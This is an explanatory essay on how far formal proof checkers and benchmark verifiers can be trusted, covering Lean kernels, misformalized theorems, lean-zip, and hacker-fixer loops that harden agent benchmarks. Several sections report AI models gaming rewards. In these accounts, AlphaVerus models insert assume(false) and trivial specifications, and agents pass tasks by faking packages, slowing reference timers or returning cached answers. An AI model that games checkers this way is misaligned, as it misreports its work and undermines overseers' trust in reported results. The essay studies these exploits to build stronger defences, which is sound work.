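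Lean now comes with a command that runs a proof through six checkers: the official kernel, a version of it with stronger memory protection, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. These represent only about three designs, because lean4lean closely follows the official kernel and con-ron is a translation of con-leche. The last column of the table gives 1 in 8 for three kernels and 1 in 64 for six. The real chance should be lower than 1 in 8, since a consistency proof puts the chance of an exploitable bug in con-leche well below one half.

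### A $256 bet

In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification made a public bet of $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts. One of them expects that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes comparator but is flawed. The bet requires that at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof, and that the flaw go undetected for at least 48 hours. Either a subtly wrong theorem statement or a bug in Lean would count as a flaw.

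The bettor who expects this argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on proof checkers, and that such training keeps producing models that cheat. It isn't clear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs by looking for them or a model discovered some while gaming a reward. The bettor also doubts, based on experience in computer security, that anyone can find every hole in advance.

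The other bettor, who writes metaprograms for Lean, agrees that more bugs will turn up and that models will exploit them, but expects experts to notice quickly. An exploit has to use unusual commands, which are easy to search for, and to go unnoticed it must look normal under every kind of inspection. The false Collatz disproof failed one such inspection, since writing its invalid definition as ordinary Lean source produced an error before the definition reached the kernel. Comparator's exported text also can't run code, so experts can study a suspicious proof safely.

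The disagreement is therefore about how long experts would take to notice a false proof. Proofs found by automatic search often get no expert attention. If a training run rewards a million proofs, nobody will spend two days on each, and the model could learn to use an exploit long before anyone examined a proof that relied on it. The second bettor's argument is much stronger for a single famous theorem, because many people would want to examine the proof.

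### Proofs too long to read

Expert inspection becomes harder as proofs grow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on 4 September 2026, has 13 million lines, which AI generated in 11 days. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a mathematician's attempt to compile this proof for Anthropic, which failed because the machine ran out of memory. The proof compiled after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

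Nobody can read 13 million lines closely enough to rule out a hidden exploit, so confidence in such a proof depends on the checkers. De Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs to separate kernels won't work at the largest scales. One project already has over 50 million lines, and some propose libraries of more than a billion. The largest proofs may therefore be the hardest to check with a second kernel, even though they need it most.

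There is other evidence for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematicians had accepted a proof decades earlier. The AI therefore had a genuine argument to formalise, and p was above zero. The same is true of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026. When a formal proof is of a new result, there is no earlier proof, so agreement between kernels matters more. One of the Arena's valid test proofs is a 1.5-gigabyte file labelled "navier-stokes-euler", apparently from one of the year's new results on fluid flow. The official kernel, nanoda and con-leche all accept it.

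Formal checking may already be preventing errors in new work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, but with so few retractions that could be chance.

A formal proof is also easier to recheck than a program that has passed its tests. After developers fix a bug in a kernel, anyone can run old proofs through the new version and find those that relied on the bug. New tests can expose faults in an old program too, but someone has to think of the right inputs. The corrected kernel rechecks every step, so nobody has to guess where the fault is, although it will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

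## Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Comparator confirms that a candidate proves the theorem in the challenge file, but someone has to write that theorem. Translating a problem from ordinary language into Lean is error-prone, and a formal statement that doesn't match the intended problem is called a misformalization. A misformalization is a specification gap, so adding more kernels doesn't help.

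### True for an unintended reason

Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a shop never loses money, and writes "revenue − costs ≥ 0" with both amounts as natural numbers. The proof takes one line, because no natural number is below zero. The theorem holds even for a shop that earns 2 and spends 3.

A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its conditions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an endless repeating word whose smallest period is N, the smallest positive shift that leaves the word unchanged. An early Lean version required that no natural number below N be a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so no word meets the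 condition. A model could therefore prove the theorem from the contradiction in a few lines, without using any facts about words. The correct condition is that no number from 1 to N − 1 is a period.

Other mistakes make a true claim false. One problem in the FormalMath collection compares the numbers of the form a² + 1 with those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. The second set contains all of these numbers and also 1. With Lean's subtraction, however, b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5, so the second set loses 1 and 2 and no longer contains the first.

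A mistake that makes a statement false mostly wastes computing time, because no search can prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried two provers on 20 statements with machine-confirmed flaws, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other solved 2. A mistake that makes a statement too easy does more harm, because the search reports a success.

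### Why search finds the easy reading

A search can exploit a flawed statement without looking for flaws, because it is more likely to find a short proof than a long one. Suppose a model gets each line of a proof right 90% of the time. A five-line proof from contradictory conditions then succeeds in 59% of attempts, while a 100-line proof of the intended result succeeds in about 0.003%. If the statement allows both, the search will almost always return the short one. So even with a correct kernel, where q is zero relative to the formal statement, q can be close to one relative to the intended problem.

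Running a prover on a whole collection has a similar effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems have flawed statements that are easy to prove by accident, and a prover solves 80% of those but only 1% of the rest. It proves about 50 statements, and 40 of them are flawed, even though only one in 20 was flawed in the whole collection.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes this pattern in Google DeepMind's public collection of Lean statements, which includes 1,642 open research problems. Automated provers regularly attempt to prove or disprove the statements, and people who inspect the results mainly find misformalizations.

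Even a correct statement may cover only part of a problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine statements from the collection's Erdős problems. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, these came from seven problems, of which the proofs unambiguously settled only four. Of the other three results, one settled two of the problem's three parts, one concerned a variant, and one depended on the meaning of "density".

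### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, the start-up Harmonic announced that its AI system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (Mindplex, 2025) describes the statement it proved as a variant of the problem.

The problem is about making whole numbers by adding powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each base's powers at most once. The bases d must satisfy

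Σ 1/(d − 1) ≥ 1.

For 3, 4 and 7 the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, so they just qualify.

In the version that Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of every base. A short argument then shows that the powers can make every whole number:

1. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let N be the next power to add to the list.
2. For each base d, let dᵉ be its first power not yet on the list. Its earlier powers add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1) because dᵉ is at least N.
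3. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least N − 1, by the condition on the bases.
4. The new power is therefore at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones. If those could make every number up to their sum, adding N leaves no gap.

The harder version leaves out 1, and possibly other small powers, and asks whether sums of the remaining powers still include every sufficiently large number. The argument no longer works, since the powers of 3, 4 and 7 without 1 can't make 1 or 2, and later gaps might remain. The bases must also have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

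Lean users discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked someone who knew the problem to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, replied that it correctly expressed a question Erdős had asked, but not the original, harder one, which came from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. Erdős had asked the easier version alone, in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the easier version and speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the harder one.

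Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization. Bloom's account suggests that the mismatch was already in Erdős's writing, so a faithful translation would have reproduced it. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement contained one unintended extra condition. A proof that relied on that condition would have established less than the easier version, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it.

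The published version of Erdős problem 728 had a clearer fault. The task was to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a and b are each more than some small fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. Setting a = b = n makes both products n! × n!, and for large n it also meets the other conditions. The corrected version rules out this solution by adding an upper limit on a + b.

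In cod1r's thread *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a Harmonic employee wrote that a Lean proof leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". Even a correct formalization would not have been enough for the original version of the problem.

### How often statements are wrong

*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected misformalizations. In 48% of them, the translator misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35% came from misunderstanding how Lean represents concepts such as subtraction. These are only the errors that someone noticed, so they don't give an error rate.

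To estimate how often statements were unfaithful, the project audited 100 randomly chosen statements that weren't open problems and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from what was intended but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Half the sample was textbook results and simple supporting facts, so the rate could be higher for research-level statements.

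Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, provide a stricter test of expert review. Over ten months, they translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the translations. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%).

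For another seven papers, the audit found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem used log ℓ in an upper bound on a positive quantity. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero and the inequality fails, so the theorem requires ℓ ≥ 2. A mathematician would fill in that condition without noticing, but a Lean statement has to include it explicitly.

Browning and colleagues fixed these problems before releasing the statements. By 2 October 2026, outside teams had proved 40 of them, and no one had found another misformalization.

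Older collections have similar faults. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 of the 488 statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, were unprovable, and that others were easier than the original problems. Reported accuracy can also overstate the quality of automatic translation. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a leading translation model had a published accuracy of 97%, but a Lean expert judged only 67% of its translations correct.

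### A compression library with correct proofs

Software proofs have the same limit. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems says that for any data under one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

On its own, this theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so it would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. It covers only files that lean-zip's compressor produced, but an attacker would send a malformed one.

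In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) described an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code came with proofs, then had it fuzz the remaining code. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of nearly 106 million executions.

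| Part of the software | Do the proofs cover it? | What the fuzzing found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Yes | No memory errors |
| Archive parser, which reads ZIP files | No | A small file that crashes the program |
| Lean's runtime, which manages memory | No, they assume it works | A memory overflow |

A ZIP file records the size of its contents. The archive parser requested that much memory without checking the recorded size against the real one, so a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service, and no theorem about the parser ruled out the crash.

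The overflow came from an addition in the runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, but keeps the total in a 64-bit number, which returns to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total becomes 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and may then read in far more data than fits, overwriting other memory. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug at the time.

Neither bug made any of the theorems false. The archive parser had no specification for this behaviour, and the overflow was a gap in the implementation that the proofs relied on. The verified code had no memory errors, which is good evidence that the proofs were valuable, since ordinary compression libraries have a long history of such errors.

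### When the search writes the specification

lean-zip's specification was too narrow, but a search can do worse if it also gets to choose the specification. This happened in *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), an early system for generating verified code. It used Llama 3.1 70B to translate programs from Dafny, a language with built-in verification, into Verus, a similar system for the programming language Rust. The model wrote the specification, the code and the proof, and the Verus verifier checked that they fitted together. Accepted translations became examples for later rounds.

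The full system filtered out suspicious translations. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the filters and ran the system on 100 programs to see what the filters contributed. The model started using `assume(false)`, a debugging command that makes the verifier assume a contradiction, so any program passes. Only one translation used it at first, but that translation became an example, and the trick soon spread to the rest.

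After the researchers blocked the command, the model found other ways to pass. It wrote trivial specifications, left small gaps in others, and used a rare debugging statement that allowed infinite loops. A function that loops forever never returns a wrong answer, so it can satisfy any requirement on its output.

The full system blocked known tricks with fixed rules and used a language model to compare each translation with the original. It also had a model try to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and discarded the specification if that program passed. This test would have caught the rule that GenProg satisfied with an empty list.

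A model looking for trivial programs might miss a subtler omission in the specification. For example, if a sorting specification requires only that the output be ascending, have the right length, and contain only items from the input, a function that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 satisfies it.

### Checking the statement

The simplest precaution is for people to write or approve the statement before the search begins, and for the search to leave it unchanged. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) proposes public challenge files for well-known open problems. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations used a statement already in Formal Conjectures, with changes only to details such as notation, so OpenAI couldn't have tailored the statement to the proof.

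Reviewing a statement is also far less work than reviewing a long proof, because a reader only needs to understand the theorem and the definitions it uses, while the kernel can check millions of lines of argument. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow points out that this is still hard for the average referee when the theorem is an unfamiliar result from a new paper, which gets less scrutiny than a famous conjecture.

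Browning and colleagues' 11 mistakes show how much careful experts can miss. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which evaluates translations of textbook theorems, a majority of the human reviewers accepted at least three translations that Lean showed to be unfaithful. AI reviewers help but can raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, it caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

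Another precaution is to prove simple facts, often called sanity theorems, about each definition. One definition in Formal Conjectures was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the infinitely many coefficients above the polynomial's highest power to be odd. Those coefficients are all zero, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Anyone who tried to prove that 1 + x satisfies the definition would have discovered the mistake. The collection now contains 2,752 test and supporting statements of this kind, over a third of its total.

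A definition can pass every sanity theorem that someone thought to write and still be wrong in cases they don't cover. Sanity theorems also don't check how a theorem combines its definitions, so a statement can use only correct definitions and still omit a condition or put "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order.

Translators can also test the whole statement on cases with known answers. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every multiple of 4, and have confirmed this up to size 664. If a formal version of the conjecture fails for one of the confirmed sizes, the translation is wrong.

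But a statement that is too weak passes this test, because it holds wherever the intended statement does. The 1996 paper had proved the harder version of problem 124 for the bases 3, 4 and 7. Checking the Lean statement against that result would not have shown that it was too weak, since the easier version is also true for those bases.

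## Attacking a checker before the search does

Testing a Lean statement on known cases can expose a mistake before a prover exploits it. Developers of test suites and timers can also have an AI agent attack the checker in advance, and they can then fix the faults it finds.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first measured how many checkers needed fixing. They gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), even though they couldn't see the checkers' code. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. The models passed it in three separate ways, using fake software packages, a fake process, or a fake version of the program that reports the sizes. Blocking one would have left the other two open.

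*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, revises the count to 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). In the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, the number rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Both papers describe 3,632 recorded exploits, so the increase apparently comes from how the researchers counted tasks and not from new attacks.

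### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

The repair loop that Zhong and colleagues built uses three language-model agents:

1. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the checker without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits the checker to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited checker. If the solver passes, the edit stays. Otherwise the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

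This repeats for up to ten rounds. Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by rejecting everything.

The hacker can read the checker's code, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might later find unaided. On one GPU task, the hacker saw in the code that the speedup was the reference's time divided by the candidate's, so slowing the reference would also raise the score. Slowing it produced an apparent speedup of 93,862x. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found the trick.

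Tasks with similar checkers also share repairs. After a run on 100 KernelBench tasks, the checker for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself.

Gemini 3 Flash acted as both hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the fixed checkers. On KernelBench, the success rate fell from 62% to zero for attacks based on 15 published exploits and from 76% to zero for attacks without hints. The rates fell less on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, from 50% to 39% and from 39% to 17% respectively.

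But the final KernelBench checker also rejected every honest kernel. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. This solution didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so the solution still passed when the fixer blocked that function. One further repair, made with an honest kernel as an example, restored the acceptance rate for Gemini's honest kernels to its original 98% without letting any of the attacks through.

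On Terminal Bench, where a language model did act as solver, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, for example, a new test rejected solutions that added regularisation, a common way to keep a model from fitting its data too closely.

### What the attacker can see

Zeng and colleagues start by moving the checker into a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task asks for. They also test each edit against stored honest solutions and with a new solver. GPT-5.6 Luna ran this loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked those tasks. The first three rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

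| Test with Claude Opus 5 | Original checker | After isolation | After the loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack with no extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with descriptions of eight known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation helped most against the known exploits, which tamper with the software that runs the tests. It made little difference when the attacker could read the code, because the attacker could then look for bad output that the checker accepts. Repairs helped less with each round. After isolation, the success rate of attackers who could read the code fell by 19 points in the first two rounds and by 4 in the last five.

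The 12.1% in the first row came from a small group of tasks. If the successes had been spread evenly, three attempts per task would have broken about a third of the 102 tasks, but they broke only 18.

On KernelBench after the repairs, Opus 5's attacks never succeeded when it couldn't see the checker's code, but 81% succeeded when it could. This is a poor result for competitions that publish their checkers' code, such as KernelBot.

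The repairs to one KernelBench task, averaging the numbers in a large array, show why the process takes several rounds. The first attacks altered or copied the reference program's stored answers, so the fixer moved these out of reach. The next kernel gave correct answers during the correctness check and zeros while the timer ran, so the fixer checked the timed answers too. The hacker then calculated the answer once and returned it every time, which worked because every timed run used the same input. The fixer supplied a new input for each run, and the next three attacks failed.

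Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 attacks per task in advance and made a single repair. With access to the code, Opus 5 beat the repaired checkers in 83% of attempts, or 73% when the fixer didn't have to keep honest solutions working. Some flaws become useful to an attacker only after a repair has closed an easier route.

### Comparing a lenient checker with a strict one

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) looks for flaws using a script rather than an AI attacker. The script generates altered answers and runs each through a lenient and a strict version of the same checker. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and a response reads "I first got 12, but the final answer is 15". The lenient version, which takes the first number, accepts it, while the strict version, which reads only the marked final answer, rejects it. Each answer that only the lenient version accepts points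 to a possible flaw.

Ray tried this on checkers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests to other software, such as a calendar) and short programs, adding the strict rules one at a time. The table gives the share of wrong answers each version accepted and leaves out rules that made no difference.

| Checker | Lenient version | As Ray added rules |
|---|---:|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 83% | 23% with a marked final answer, 0% with a tight numerical tolerance |
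| Tool calls | 87% | 75% with the right tool name, 37% with the right values, 25% with no extra fields, 12% with no repeated fields, 0% with an exact format |
| Programs | 55% | 26% when only returned values count and printed text doesn't, 0% with hidden tests |

Ray planted these flaws and chose test cases that would trigger them, so the percentages don't show how often real checkers fail. The experiment does show which rule removes which errors.

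Ray also tested existing tools. Math-verify, a widely used answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the correct value without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker rejected all ten, and both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers. Jsonschema, which checks the format of structured data, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Its false-positive rate of zero therefore doesn't show whether it would reject a readable call with the wrong values.

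The comparison finds nothing if both versions accept the same wrong answer, just as a second proof kernel doesn't help if it has the same bug as the first.

Another method compares candidate programs with each other. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, generate five new inputs for programs that pass the same tests. If two programs give different answers to a problem with one correct answer, at least one program is wrong. The input then becomes a new test, with the reference solution's output as the expected answer.

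In one of their tasks, the program receives a number a and must find the largest value of gcd(a ⊕ b, a & b) for any b from 1 to a − 1. Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, ⊕ puts a 1 wherever the binary digits of a and b differ, and & puts a 1 wherever both are 1. The tests used only a = 3 and a = 7, and the answer to both is 1. A model in training learned to return 1 whenever a has the form 2ᵏ − 1. The binary digits of such a number are all 1s, so a ⊕ b = a − b and a & b = b, which gives

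gcd(a − b, b) = gcd(a, b).

The answer is therefore the largest divisor of a that is smaller than a. This is 1 for the primes 3 and 7, but 5 for 15, so testing a = 15 exposes the shortcut. On 32 tasks with two or three tests each, wrong programs passed in 22.3% of attempts. Adding tests this way cut that to 2.1%.

### Treating submitted code as hostile

Developers can also build these defences in from the start. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe a benchmark of 69 tasks in which an agent extends the same program over 5 to 15 steps. They designed its checkers assuming that the submitted code might be hostile.

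After each step, the checker copies the agent's files into a separate container and rebuilds the program from source, ignoring any compiled version the agent left behind. It runs the program under an account that can't read the expected answers or write the reward. The reward is zero if the build fails, if fewer tests run than the suite declares, or if time runs out. GenProg's evaluator, by contrast, counted a crash as a pass.

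The checkers also include tests aimed at trivial programs. In a task about laying out web pages, one setting has the same correct value for most elements. A program that always prints that value would usually get that setting right, so an element counts only if all its layout values are correct. Other tests use cases that the previous step's program fails, so an agent can't earn a reward by changing nothing.

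Zeng, Liu and Lin also attacked early versions of their checkers. In one attack, an encryption function that stored its results appeared to be 194 times as fast as the original, while the reference solution was 38 times as fast. The checker now changes the input on every timed call. After each successful attack, the developers added a new check and tested it against both the attack and the reference solutions.

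### Why programs are easier to repair

A developer can describe a flaw in a checker in one sentence, such as "every timed call uses the same input". The developer can then fix specific lines of code and keep the old attack as a regression test, which fails if the flaw returns. Other checkers can reuse the fix. Some fixes remove a whole class of attacks. For example, a separate sandbox prevents tampering with test files, and exact arithmetic prevents attacks that exploit rounding errors.

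A learned judge has no line of code that makes it approve a stock opening phrase. Developers can retrain it on phrases that fooled it and keep those phrases as regression tests, but passing those tests shows little about how it handles other phrases. Retraining also changes the judge's verdicts on other answers in ways nobody can read from its code.

The hacker-fixer loop also uses learned judgement, since language models decide whether a passing attempt was a cheat. But they do this before the search begins. The search then runs against a fixed program, so it can't look for answers that would fool those models. KernelGuard similarly turns its judge's findings into fixed rules. However, if a model mistakes a cheat for honest work, the flaw that the cheat exploited stays in the checker.

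Programmatic verifiers can also be hard to repair. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attack and patch ten benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but a second round of attacks often found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. The other benchmarks had deeper faults, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process, and needed a redesign.

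### What a failed attack shows

Testing a checker for flaws involves a limited number of attempts, and a later search may make many more. Suppose an attack works once in 100 attempts. Three attempts would all fail 97% of the time, and the hacker-fixer loop would then stop. A search with 500 candidates would have a 99% chance of finding at least one working attack.

None of the 49 attacks without hints on KernelBench succeeded, but a true success rate of 6% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. The attackers also never learned whether an attempt had passed, whereas a search gets a verdict on every candidate.

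Replaying an old exploit is an even weaker test of a repair. In one task Luo and colleagues describe, a repair removed a hidden test from the project's version history, and the recorded exploit stopped working. But another copy of the test remained on the machine, and one of seven new attempts read it.

Lu and colleagues tried repairing 256 training tasks before training began. A fixer that worked on each task separately repaired only nine, because the untrained model rarely found the flaws, and 37% of attempts during training were exploits. Continuing the repairs during training reduced exploits to 0.3% of attempts. Sharing repairs made in advance among similar tasks worked just as well, reducing exploits to 0.05%, even though two of the eight kinds of task remained unrepaired.

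Stricter checks can also reject honest solutions. When Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards for honest solutions, the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71%. Testing a checker against stored solutions helps, but they don't cover every valid approach. After one edit, a checker still accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task, and the problem appeared only when a new solver's valid solution failed because it needed an extra file. More tests don't always produce better programs either, as the C compiler in SpecBench showed.

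Requiring a repair to block the attack and still accept known good solutions helps protect against false alarms. If the supposed attack is really an honest solution, a change that blocks it will usually block other honest solutions too, and so fail this requirement. Lu and colleagues recorded 448 such false alarms, and none led to a change in a checker.

Some flaws can't be fixed by changing the checker. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to delete a file securely by overwriting its contents several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the checker would have to reject both or accept both.

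## Which tasks admit a sound check

If good and bad work leave the same evidence, no repair to the checker can help. Secure and ordinary deletion, for example, leave the same evidence inside a container. By contrast, a program can fully check a completed Sudoku by confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the grid keeps the printed clues. No wrong grid can pass, so a search can try any number of grids without exploiting the checker.

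### Four conditions

A check is this reliable if the program that runs it is correct and the task meets four conditions:

1. Someone has stated the required property exactly, so that every candidate either has it or lacks it.
2. A person can review the statement and judge whether it matches what people want.
3. The check covers every case in the statement, not a sample of them.
4. The candidate is inert data, which the checker reads but never runs.

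An exact specification still needs review, because it can leave out part of the task. GenProg satisfied the requirement "the output is in ascending order" by returning an empty list. Checking every possible input rules out special-cased output, because no case is left untested. If the check never runs the candidate, the candidate can't interfere by overwriting a comparison function or changing a clock.

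Inert data can still trigger a bug in the program that reads it, as Hanson's malformed number did in Lean. A short checker and a simple format make such bugs less likely. If the checker is correct and all four conditions are met, no wrong candidate passes, however long the search runs.

Coverage is usually the hardest condition to meet, and the difficulty depends on the kind of claim. A single example is enough to prove that something exists, but not to prove a claim about every input.

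### Witnesses

A witness is an object whose required property a program can check directly. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the factors of a large number as an example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product N is practically impossible, but the paper notes that checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The task must still be stated carefully, because if it requires only two whole numbers whose product is N, then 1 and N will pass.

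A more striking witness appeared in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using polynomials in its coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it scales volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it can't send two points to the same place. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

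f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

A computer can expand the determinant directly, but a substitution makes it short enough to work out by hand. When x is not zero, let r = 1/x, s = y + 1/x and w = f₃. The map then becomes

f₁ = rs + s² − ws³, f₂ = 2r + 4s − 3ws², f₃ = w.

The determinant of a calculation in two steps is the product of the determinants of the steps. The step from (x, y, z) to (r, s, w) has determinant (−1/x²) × 1 × (−x³) = x. The step from (r, s, w) to (f₁, f₂, f₃) has determinant

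s(4 − 6ws) − 2(r + 2s − 3ws²) = −2r = −2/x.

The product is −2. Since the determinant is a polynomial and equals −2 wherever x is not zero, it must equal −2 everywhere.

It remains to find two points with the same image.

| Point (x, y, z) | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because a map can apply these formulas to three coordinates and leave the others unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out. The two-dimensional case is still open.

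Finding the counterexample was much harder than checking it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification extremely quick but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the example. For a typical map of this degree, the determinant could have more than a thousand non-constant terms, all of which must cancel in a counterexample.

The task meets all four conditions. The conjecture has a short, exact statement that mathematicians have studied for decades, the algebra covers every point at once, the candidate is three formulas, and separate programs can repeat the check. *Jacobian conjecture solution* checks the candidate with a little Mathematica code, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their file,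 *Theory Jacobian_Counterexample*, also protects against misformalization with a sanity theorem, which proves that its rule for differentiating polynomials agrees with the usual definition of a derivative.

A witness settles only claims that something exists. A search that finds no counterexample in two dimensions doesn't show that the conjecture is true there. That would require a proof, which a program can also check as inert data, provided the checker's kernel is reliable.

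### Complete finite tests

A program can sometimes check a claim about every input by testing them all. This is feasible for a function of one 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible inputs, but not for a function of two 64-bit numbers, which has about 3 × 10³⁸. Even then, a theorem can sometimes reduce the cases to a number small enough to test.

Sorting networks, for example, can be tested completely. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which names two positions in a list and swaps the items there if they are in the wrong order. Sixteen different numbers can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, but by the zero-one principle, a network sorts every list of 16 items if it sorts all 65,536 lists of 16 zeros and ones. Testing a 60-comparison network on all of those lists takes fewer than four million comparisons.

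A small faulty network shows why the principle holds. It compares the first item with the second, then the second with the third. Given 3, 2, 1, it produces 2, 3, 1 and then 2, 1, 3, which is still out of order. Replacing every number that is at least 2 with a one, and every smaller number with a zero, turns the input into 1, 1, 0 and the output into 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order.

The replacement never reverses the order of two items, so the network moves the zeros and ones just as it moved the original numbers. (If two items become equal, swapping them makes no difference.) If a network leaves a larger number in front of a smaller one, using the larger number as the cut-off gives a list of zeros and ones that the network also fails to sort. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones therefore sorts every list.

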